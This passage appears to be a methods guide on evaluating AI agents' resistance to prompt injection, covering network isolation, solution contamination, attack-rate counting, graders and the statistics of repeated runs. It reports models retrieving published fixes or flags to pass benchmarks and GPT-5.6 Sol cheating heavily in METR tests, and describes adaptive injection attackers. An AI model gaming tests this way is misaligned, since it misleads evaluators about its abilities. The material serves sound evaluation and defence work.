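The record should list the addresses and services the agent could reach and describe what happened to all other traffic. These rules can determine the result of a resistance test, as in Zhu and colleagues' trials of network isolation, because a blocked connection stops data theft even when the agent obeys the attacker. To measure the agent's own resistance, it is better to redirect the traffic to a mock server and count the attempts to send data.

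In 2026, several misconfigured evaluations reached real systems, so evaluators have to verify the network settings as well as record them. They can test them from inside the environment, using the agent's account, by trying to open an outside website, look up an outside domain name and contact another machine on the evaluator's network. They should repeat the check after any change to the harness or sandbox, and save the results with the run.

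### When the agent can look up the answer

An open network can also let the agent find the solution. CAISI calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information that the evaluators did not intend to provide and that would not exist in the situation they are trying to imitate. Unlike contamination of the training data, this happens during the test, so it can occur even if the benchmark appeared after the model's training ended.

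Cybench is a benchmark of challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the agent has to obtain a secret string called a flag. Competitors had published many of the solutions. In November 2025, CAISI reported that in its own evaluations, GPT-5 had downloaded one of these solutions, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted the match. Across 40 tasks, CAISI confirmed three successes of this kind for GPT-5 and one for o3. It also found that a configuration file that agents could read contained a flag, so blocking internet access would not have removed every way to get a flag without solving the challenge.

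CAISI allowed internet access during SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install packages. In two cases, o3 instead downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and read how the developers had fixed the bug. CAISI may have missed other cases, because it used a language model to search the transcripts and had people check the successful cases the model found.

Jain found much larger effects in a study of newer models. Jain ran SWE-bench Pro, another collection of past software problems, in a standard harness and in a stricter one. The stricter harness removed the project's version history before the agent started and blocked internet access except through a proxy to approved package registries.

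| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 points |

A separate audit suggests why. Jain had a language model review 731 of Opus 4.8's transcripts with the pass/fail results hidden. The model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving the known fix. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all the transcripts and in the version history in 9%.

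Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Composer, which competes with Claude, and the article presents Cursor's private benchmark as a better alternative to public ones. But the strict harness hurt Composer most and widened Opus 4.8's lead from 12.4 points to 19.0, so the results make Cursor's own model look worse. A more serious limitation is that blocking the web also removes documentation and other legitimate help, so the drop in scores reflects the loss of that help as well as the loss of access to answers.

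The size of the effect also depends on more than the model. Jain found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on SWE-bench Pro in the strict harness. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, the same model lost 6.9 points on the same benchmark when the researchers removed only the future version history. Different prompts or harnesses may have made the agent more or less likely to look at that history. An evaluator can't assume that a leak is harmless because another team's agent didn't use it.

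Jain's proxy allows package registries, so it may still permit one method CAISI saw o3 use, which was to install the newest version of a library through the ordinary package manager. A package mirror frozen before the date of the fix would prevent this while still letting the agent install what it needs. Security tasks based on known flaws have the same problem, because a newer package, the public patch or a published exploit can reveal the answer.

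Some tests provide such information on purpose. Lee and Brumley give every agent the patch to measure whether it can build an exploit once a fix is public. Internet access can also be legitimate if the evaluator wants to know what an attacker with a browser could do. The record then has to list what the agent could look up, because a score does not show that the agent could have found the flaw itself if a published exploit was available to it.

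## Recording the attacks and the grader

### What the rate counts

Evaluators can calculate very different attack success rates from the same test, depending on whether they count tasks or individual attempts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user, on 1,024 tasks each. On each task, an automated attacker first tried an existing prompt injection, usually one found on a real website. If that failed, the attacker rewrote it and tried again, stopping at the first success or after 64 attempts in all. Against an agent driven by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it succeeded on 93.55% of the tasks. It averaged 9.73 attempts per task, counting 64 for each task where it never succeeded, so only about 9.6% of the individual attempts worked.

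A report could give either figure as the attack success rate. The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* divided successes by attempts, so its highest rate for any model, 8.5%, is not comparable with 93.55%. "Attempt" also needs a definition. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The overall success rate is 3.2% if every try counts as an attempt, or 12.8% if only submissions do.

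A record of the attacks should cover at least these items:

| Item | What to record | Entry for *BrowseSafe++* |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact set of starting attacks | 1,024 entries sampled from the benchmark |
| Tuning target | System attacked while the attacks were being developed | Each agent separately |
| Attacker | People or models, with their prompts | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 as writers, Opus 4.7 as critic |
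| Feedback | What the attacker learns from a failure | The agent's response and the unmet parts of the goal |
| Budget | Attempts, queries or computation per target | 64 attempts per task |
| Stopping rule | When the attacker gives up or stops early | First confirmed success |
| Goals | What the attacks try to achieve | A changed answer or a changed state, such as a sent message |

Teams should give a benchmark's repository and commit along with its name, because two teams reporting "AgentDojo" scores may have run different attacks. For example, NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* is a modified copy of AgentDojo in which CAISI fixed bugs in the original attack scenarios and added new malicious tasks, such as downloading and running an unknown program.

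The tuning target includes any defences. Chen and colleagues placed a detector in front of the Flash-Lite agent, and the detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections. But when the attacker could revise its injections against the agent and detector together, the attacker succeeded on 84.18% of tasks within 64 attempts.

The feedback an attacker gets can matter as much as the number of attempts. The *BrowseSafe++* attacker had a critic model that studied each failed run, whereas someone who plants text on a website may never see how an agent responded. Success rates also depend on the attacker's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded on 40.57% of tasks where it only had to change the answer, but on 7.90% where it had to change files, messages or other stored data.

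### Success within k attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. A 1% success rate per attempt is therefore reassuring only if something limits the number of attempts.

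The formula can be badly wrong when success rates differ between tasks. If half the tasks have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half can't be attacked at all, the average is still 1%, but the success rate after 100 attempts is about 43%. In CAISI's tests, average success rose only from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, although the formula gives almost 100%. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and some succeeded far more often than others. One task that almost never works would be enough to hold the average near 80%. Evaluators should therefore calculate success within k attempts for each task and then average the results.

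Independence also fails when the attacker learns from its mistakes. The third column below applies the formula to the first-attempt rates in *BrowseSafe++*:

| Agent's model | First attempt | Formula for 64 attempts | Observed within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
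| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% |

The prediction is far too high for Sonnet 5, probably because many tasks resisted every version of the attack. It is far too low for GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, because the attacker improved over successive attempts. The close match for Flash-Lite is a coincidence, since the formula gives 28% after eight attempts, when the attacker had already succeeded on 78.91% of tasks.

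A measured curve is therefore better than an extrapolation. If evaluators save the number of the attempt that first succeeded on each task, readers can work out the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Stopping at the first success saves money, but it doesn't show how reliably the successful attack works.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set would have produced the results in the first-attempt column, which rank the models incorrectly. On the original injections, Sonnet 5 looked less secure than GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. Against the adapted attacks, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven models and Kimi K2 was the least.

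CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, found a similar problem in its agent-hijacking tests of January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked much more secure than its previous version until attacks written for it raised the attack success rate from 11% to 81%. CAISI developed these attacks in AgentDojo's simulated office workspace, but they also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments. The model is now old, so the figures don't describe current agents, but later research on AgentDojo shows the same pattern.

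In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a small language model to write endings for a standard injection, with up to 260 queries for each pair of user task and attack goal. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of AgentDojo's fixed templates succeeded 23.60% of the time and the trained attacker 58.00%. The rates for GPT-5 nano were 1.60% and 11.49%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, the templates never succeeded, but the trained attacker succeeded 21.88% of the time. Part of each gap may come from the trained attacker's larger number of attempts rather than better writing.

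Fixed sets also go out of date because real attacks change. *BrowseSafe++* records when a deployed browser agent encountered each injection. Attempts to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026, and new combinations of attack type, position and goal appeared in every quarter of 2026. The mix partly reflects which pages the agent visited and what the collection filter caught. Evaluators can use the dates to test a detector only on attacks that appeared after a chosen cutoff.

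An adaptive attacker is harder to repeat because the models that write the attacks are usually hosted and may produce different text each time, and an early difference changes every later revision. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker also starts with a memory and a bank of earlier attacks, which a second team would need. Repeating an attack is even harder when only a description is published. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr had to write their own version of an earlier evolutionary attack to compare it with their method, because its developers had not released the code. If that version was weaker than the original, the comparison makes the new method look better than it should.

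The best remedy is to report both kinds of score and archive the adaptive attacker's attempts, which then become a fixed set for later tests, including tests of newer models. The archive should contain both failed and successful attempts, in order, with the feedback the attacker received after each.

An attack that worked once may not work again, so evaluators should replay each successful attack several times in the original configuration before archiving it. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, took attacks that had compromised an agent in one harness and replayed them with the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 succeeded. The change of harness probably explains much of the drop, but some of it may be chance, because *INFUSE* selected attacks that had succeeded before, and those that succeeded by luck are less likely to work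 again. Repeated replays in the original harness would help show how much of the drop is due to chance.

### Code and model graders

*INFUSE* also shows that the measured compromise rate depends on the grader. It tested 19 models on 40 tasks with 56 kinds of attack and graded the runs in two ways. Code checked the agent's container for evidence such as stolen files or changed credentials, and GPT-4o-mini judged from the transcript whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Without defences, the average share of runs graded as compromised was 19.6% with the GPT-4o-mini judge and 15.4% with the code checks.

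The two graders disagreed more often than these averages suggest, giving different verdicts on 10.80% of all runs, including those with defences. The judge alone found a compromise in 3,367 runs, and the code alone found one in 1,022. The researchers inspected 50 of these cases. When only the judge found a compromise, the agent had usually begun to follow the injection without finishing. When only the code found one, an ordinary action had usually happened to match the evidence it checks for. The paper reports 41,824 attack runs, but its counts of agreement and disagreement add up to only 40,625, so about 1,200 runs may lack one of the verdicts.

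The choice of grader can change which model looks more secure. Attacks compromised GPT-5.4 less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo when graded by the judge (12.6% against 16.8%), but more often when graded by the code (19.6% against 7.5%).

Code is the better grader when success leaves a definite trace, such as an email sent to the attacker's address, because anyone can rerun the same check. A model judge is useful when success depends on meaning, such as whether the agent misled the user. The competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* used both in 32 of its 41 scenarios. Code checked for the harmful action, and a model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as hiding the attack from the user. An attack counted as successful only if every score exceeded 7. The organisers based this threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the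 new data, so a different threshold might have given noticeably different success rates.

A judge also needs to be checked against human annotators. On a sample of 219 *INFUSE* runs, GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately with the annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement) and missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the annotators judged that the agent had complied. A majority vote of three judges from different developers reached a kappa of 0.92. The researchers deliberately included many runs on which the judges disagreed, so the single judge may be more accurate on ordinary runs.

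The record should identify the judge as precisely as the driving model, with its snapshot, settings and full prompt. It should also state what part of the transcript the judge was given, how software extracted the verdict, and how any votes were combined. Nguyen and colleagues publish the *INFUSE* judge's prompt but name the model only as `gpt-4o-mini`, an alias that does not specify a snapshot. Verdicts can also change when the same judge is rerun. When they ran theirs again on 388 saved runs, it gave the same verdict on 90.2%.

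Small changes in wording can matter too. The *BrowseSafe++* judge's instructions define an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieves the malicious goal, but define an injection as "followed" if the agent makes any move towards that goal, even an unsuccessful one. A report that used "success" for both would combine two different measurements.

### Timeouts, crashes, refusals and cheating

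Some runs end without a clear result, and the rule for counting them can change the score more than the agent's behaviour does. Suppose that in 200 attack runs, 20 attacks succeed, 120 fail, and 60 end in a timeout, crash or refusal by a filter. The attack success rate is 10% if the evaluator counts those 60 as failures and 14.3% if the evaluator excludes them. It would be 40% if all 60 had succeeded. Evaluators should publish the count for each outcome so that readers can calculate all three rates.

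In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate as scored by the judge, at 3.2%, but the researchers warn that a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure does not show resistance. In 972 of the benchmark's attack runs, the logs contain no model calls, so the agent never read the injected text.

In a *BrowseSafe++* test of whether models can detect injections, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 18.23% of the clean HTML pages and 41.99% of the attacked ones. It wrongly flagged 6.53% of the clean pages it did classify. Counting each refusal as a flag raised this false-alarm rate to 23.57%. *BrowseSafe++* reports both rates, which is better than choosing one, because a refusal might stop an attack in a real product but would also stop legitimate work.

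The evaluation organisation METR encountered a more extreme case in June 2026. It was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The tasks involved software rather than security. METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model tested in the same harness, and that the measurement depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. R&D World gives the results under three rules:

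| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, discarding the runs also removed data from some of the most informative tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

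When an agent finds a flag in a configuration file instead of breaking into the target, evaluators have to decide whether to count it as a success. They should write the counting rule before the test, label the affected runs and publish the score under each reasonable version of the rule. The rule also has to cover attacks that could not have succeeded in the test environment. For instance, the *BrowseSafe++* judge must leave the result blank if the environment doesn't support the malicious goal.

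### Keeping runs for re-grading

Nguyen and colleagues re-graded 2,996 saved *INFUSE* runs with three judges. Individually, the judges classified between 18.4% and 19.5% of the runs as compromised. The rate was 17.6% when at least two judges had to agree and 15.1% when all three did.

The code checks in *INFUSE* examine the container before it shuts down, so repeating them also requires the final files, database contents and network records, or a saved copy of the container. For each run, the archive should also include the attack's identifier, the attempt number, why the run ended, and each grader's verdict and explanation.

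Storage space is rarely a good reason to leave out these records. An earlier release of *INFUSE*, with about 39,000 runs, took up roughly 12 GB as raw logs and 37 MB in a compressed format. Saved containers need more space, but evaluators could reduce it by keeping only the files that changed.

### Attacks too dangerous to publish

Some attacks would help criminals if evaluators published them. Evaluators can keep the text of these attacks private and publish a hash of each one. Anyone who later receives the text can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed, but outsiders can't run the attack or judge its quality from the hash alone. If an attack is short or follows a known template, someone might guess the text and check the guess against the hash. Adding a secret random string to the text before hashing prevents this, but the evaluator needs to keep the string with the attack so that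 the hash can be checked later.

Transcripts need the same care because they contain the attacks. Evaluators can replace the injected text with its hash in the public copy, but a judge may then not be able to tell whether the agent followed the injected text. Anyone re-grading the runs would need access to the full transcripts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition whose organisers gave different groups different levels of access. They published the test software without the attack texts, and separately released 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen but did not work on any closed model. They offer to run the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks on request. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a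 Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements.

This arrangement allows an independent check without publishing the strongest attacks. The 95 published attacks are useful for testing whether the software works, but they are a poor test of a strong model because the organisers chose attacks that failed to transfer. Sharing attacks with developers helps them fix weaknesses, but a later model may then do well on the private set because its developer trained it on those attacks. The record should therefore state who received the attacks and when.

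A third party that reruns a private test should publish the hash of the attack set, the configuration it used and the count of each outcome. It should also disclose any control the developer had over the report. METR, for example, states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

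## Repeating a run and deciding whether two results agree

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark that hides attacks in the skills and local files a coding agent uses, ran the same 60 attack cases three times on the same agent, Codex with GPT-5.4. The attacks succeeded 25, 25 and 29 times, giving attack success rates of 42%, 42% and 48%. To decide whether such results agree, an evaluator needs to know why identical settings give different results, how large the differences usually are, and how large a difference would matter.

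### Why identical settings give different results

Fixing the seed makes a model's random choices repeatable, and setting the temperature to zero removes them. Neither guarantees the same output, because the probabilities the model computes can still change slightly between runs.

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but that users can't control which batch their request joins. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

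Differences can also arise without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports them even when every request was sent alone, depending on whether the server recalculated the start of the prompt or reused stored work from an earlier request. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. Differences caused by the serving software are not due to chance, and repeating the run on the same software would not reveal them.

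Small differences grow over an agent's steps because each choice becomes part of the input to the next. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, gives an upper bound on the probability that two runs match completely. If a run contains L random choices, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, the bound is κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and L = 200, it is about 13%.

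In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. For another model in the same harness, temperature zero only delayed the typical first difference from token 5 to token 56.

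### Deterministic inference and its cost

Evaluators who serve a model themselves can remove the batching effect with batch-invariant inference, which performs each request's calculations in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published the method in September 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it produced 1,000 identical outputs from Qwen3-8B with a slowdown of about 61.5%, which the developers of the serving program SGLang later reduced to about 34%. *Same Request, Different Answer* notes that SGLang's developers measured performance with prompt caching turned off, so the slowdown in normal use may differ.

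*LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a shared batch needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower calculations, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) found that batch-invariant matrix multiplication, one of the main operations in a language model, could take up to 36.2 times as long as the standard version, though the slowdown for a complete model is much smaller. Both papers propose faster alternatives, which is a reason to emphasize the slowdown. A security evaluation that runs overnight on its own server can usually tolerate a slowdown of a third or more.

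Deterministic inference is most useful for checking a rebuild or finding a harness fault, because any difference in output then points to something other than the model's arithmetic. It doesn't make tools, clocks or live websites repeatable, and users of hosted models generally can't switch it on.

Deterministic inference also doesn't make a score more precise. A deterministic run repeated 1,000 times is still a single sample of what the agent might do. Evaluators who want runs to be repeatable and also want to measure how much results vary can use deterministic inference with a published list of different seeds.

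Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeating a run, because it can change the behaviour under test. One model in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that temperature barely changed the success rate of a single jailbreak attempt on one Llama 2 model, but that more prompts had a measurable chance of success at higher temperatures. A test at temperature zero could therefore miss attacks that would work for someone who keeps trying.

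### How much scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest study of this variation so far. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and put each combination through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 task runs in total. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, measured as the gap between a combination's best and worst scores across its ten passes. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, and it was no smaller at temperature zero.

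They also calculated how many complete runs per agent are needed to detect a real improvement reliably. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A gain of 2 or 3 points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of progress.

Those figures come from coding. The repeat tests on security tasks are much smaller, but they suggest a similar amount of noise. In *SkillSafetyBench*, the standard deviation over the three runs was 3.8 points on 60 cases. This is similar to the coding result after adjusting for the number of tasks. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of that number, so 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 4.3 points on 60.

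Results for parts of a benchmark are far less stable than its total. *SkillSafetyBench* divides its 60 cases into six groups of ten. Between the first two runs, the total stayed at 25, but the count changed in five of the six groups and rose from two to six in one of them. An agent's weaknesses would therefore have ranked differently after the second run than after the first.

Attackers driven by language models also add variation. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) ran each of six combinations of model and attack setting three times. The standard deviation of the attack success rate averaged 7.1 points and ranged from 0 to 11.5. Three runs are too few for a standard deviation of 0 to show that the rate doesn't vary.

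Capability tests show the same instability. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether an agent could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The agent reproduced 56 in the first run and 52 in an identical second run, but the result differed between runs for 18 flaws. It reproduced 11 of these only in the first run and seven only in the second.

### The uncertainty in one rate

A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with an observed one. The Wilson interval is a good default for attack success rates because it works better than the textbook "plus or minus" formula when the sample is small or the rate is near zero. For an observed rate p̂ from n independent attempts, its limits are

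[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed, the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%. For the first *SkillSafetyBench* run, with 25 successes in 60 cases, it runs from 30% to 54%, so the 48% in the third run is no surprise.

When no attack succeeds, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the agent is certainly immune. If the true success rate is p, the chance that 100 independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so 0 successes in 100 attacks gives a 95% upper bound of about 3%. The Wilson interval gives 3.7%, because it leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one. To bring the bound below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 attacks without a success.

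### Comparing two rates

Evaluators often compare two rates by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this is a crude test. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in mobile apps, reports that the intervals for its five agents all overlap. The highest rate was 38%, with an interval from 26% to 52%, and the lowest was 20%, with an interval from 11% to 33%. The intervals imply 50 configurations per agent, and directly comparing 19 successes with 10 gives a p-value of about 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. This is borderline evidence of a difference, and it is weaker than it looks because these two agents have the largest gap of the ten possible pairs.

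Before a test, evaluators can calculate how many attempts they need to detect a given difference. For two true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number per arm (each of the two configurations) is

n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.84 applies to a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, which detects a real difference of the specified size four times out of five. Distinguishing 5% from 8% takes about 1,055 independent attempts per arm, compared with about 140 for 5% and 15%, and about 4,200 for 40% and 43%. Many agent benchmarks have only 50 to 200 tasks, so a single run of each agent can detect only large differences.

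A paired comparison, which uses the same tasks in both arms, is more precise than an unpaired one because it removes much of the variation that arises when some tasks are easy and others hard for almost any agent. With one run per arm, McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose result changed. In *Patch-to-PoC*, 11 changed in one direction and seven in the other, and 18 fair coin tosses would often split at least this unevenly (p = 0.48). The 95% interval for the 4-point difference is −4 to 12 points. It would have been about −10 to 18 if the two runs had used different flaws.

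With several runs per task, evaluators can average each task's results in each arm, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the interval from the spread of those differences. A paired interval requires the results for each task. If a published record gives only the totals, another team has to use the wider, unpaired interval.

### Repeats are not extra tasks

Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give 1,000 results, but they are not 1,000 independent results. If an agent always falls for one attack and never for another, repeating the two attacks adds nothing. The correlation ρ between attempts at the same task measures how far this is true. With r attempts at each of n tasks, the results carry about as much information about similar tasks as

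nr / [ 1 + (r − 1)ρ ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 results are worth about 182, and no number of repeats would make them worth more than 200.

Related tasks can cause the same problem. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner in which a language model judged 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times each. The model read the places in small batches, and its changes of verdict were strongly correlated within a batch (0.71) but not between batches. The 509 places where it contradicted itself came from only 153 batches. Similarly, the 18 perfect runs that two models achieved in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* were three repeats of six closely related variants.

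One remedy is to keep related results together when calculating the interval. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents' memory, includes several questions about each poisoned case. Its bootstrap repeatedly draws a random sample of whole cases and recalculates the rate for each sample. Drawing individual questions would have treated them as independent and probably made the intervals too narrow.

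### What NIST's mixed models add

Whether more repeats help depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The same distinction applies to attack success rates.

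Suppose that 100 attack tasks have an average success rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task. The standard error, the typical error that chance produces in the estimated rate, would be:

| What the rate describes | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 attacks | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| All similar attacks | 3.0 points | 2.2 points |

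Repeated runs help a great deal in checking whether a second team has reproduced a result on the same attacks. Estimating how the agent would handle new attacks of the same kind requires more tasks, and repeats help much less with that.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

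log[ p / (1 − p) ] = ability of the system − difficulty of the question

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The model treats the difficulties as a random sample from a larger population, usually one with a bell-shaped distribution. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, says that it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals.

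The model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical fallacies, both averaged roughly 83%. The language models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more between table questions. In a security test, this would distinguish an agent that always falls for the same few attacks from one that occasionally falls for any of them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which recommends several runs per task and uses five in its own research, points out that developers can target consistent failures but not occasional ones.

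The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. There are some ways to check these assumptions, but a small benchmark provides little data for doing so. The model also cannot reliably estimate an agent's ability to resist attacks if none succeed, because the data then set no upper limit on that ability. For a simple comparison of two agents on shared tasks, the paired method is easier to explain and usually sufficient. A mixed model is more useful with many agents, repeated attempts and grouped tasks.

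### A rule for agreement

"No significant difference" does not mean that two results agree. A test with ten tasks would rarely find a significant difference between any two agents. To show agreement, evaluators have to rule out every difference large enough to matter, and they need to decide what that size is before they see the results:

1. **Choose the margin.** This is the smallest difference that would change a decision. Five points may be reasonable when the original attack success rate was 40%, but it is far too generous when the rate was 1%.
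2. **Choose the target.** State whether the claim concerns these exact tasks or similar tasks in general.
3. **Run a pilot.** Repeat a sample of tasks a few times to see how often results change, and use this to set the number of tasks and repeats.
4. **Write down the rule.** Include how to count failed runs, and whether a second round of testing will follow an inconclusive first one. Adding runs until the results agree makes false agreement more likely.
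5. **Alternate the two configurations.** If both are still available, running them in turn on the same machines keeps a change in server load or resources from affecting only one.
6. **Keep every run.** *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. Combining runs and counting every flaw reproduced at least once has a similar effect. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the second full run raised the count from 56 to 63, and repeating the remaining failures added one more, though the agent had not improved.

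The rule itself can use the 90% interval for the difference between the two rates. (A 90% interval is standard here because it gives a 5% risk of error at each end.) With a margin of 5 points, the possible conclusions are:

| 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 points | The results agree |
| 1 to 4 points | There is probably a difference, but it is too small to matter |
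| −3 to 11 points | Inconclusive |
| 7 to 15 points | The results disagree |

The third row is the actual interval for the two *Patch-to-PoC* runs, which used identical settings and lacked only enough data to show agreement. If results change as often as they did there, showing agreement within 5 points with 80% power would take about 620 tasks run once in each arm. If the claim is only about the same 100 tasks, seven runs of each task in each arm would be enough, or two for a margin of 10 points. The free software package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) can calculate intervals from a spreadsheet of repeated runs, but the evaluator still has to choose the margin.

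Tests in which an agent produces a list of flaws need a further check, because two lists of the same length can have different contents. The ten Pillow scans each reported between 125 and 147 flaws, but of the 243 different flaws they reported in total, only 56 appeared in every scan. *Agentic Security* suggests dividing the number of findings two runs share by the number that appear in either. One Pillow scan typically contained about 79% of another's findings, which gives a score of about 0.65. A second team that scored 0.65 against the original list would therefore have matched it about as closely as the original team's repeat scans matched each other.

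## Comparing scores after the driving model has changed

The rule for agreement works when both results come from the same configuration. But the driving model often changes between two security scores, and the harness, attacks or safeguards may change too. A lower attack success rate could come from the new model, one of the other changes or chance.

### Two checkpoints under one name

The UK AI Security Institute tests attacking agents on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. Two checkpoints (states of a model saved at different points in its development) were both called Claude Mythos Preview. One finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10, though ten runs is a small sample.

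Fisher's exact test suits counts this small. Suppose that the checkpoints were equally capable, so that only chance determined how the nine successes fell among the 20 runs. The probability that exactly three would fall to the first checkpoint is

C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960 ≈ 0.15

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding every split that is at least as uneven, in either direction, gives p ≈ 0.37. Two equally capable checkpoints would therefore differ by this much more than a third of the time, so these runs alone do not establish an improvement.

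These results neither establish nor rule out a difference between the checkpoints, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to 60 points. With three successes for the first checkpoint, the second would have needed nine for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% four times out of five would take about 40 runs per checkpoint. If that costs too much, evaluators can compare how far the agent got in each run, which gives more information than whether it finished.

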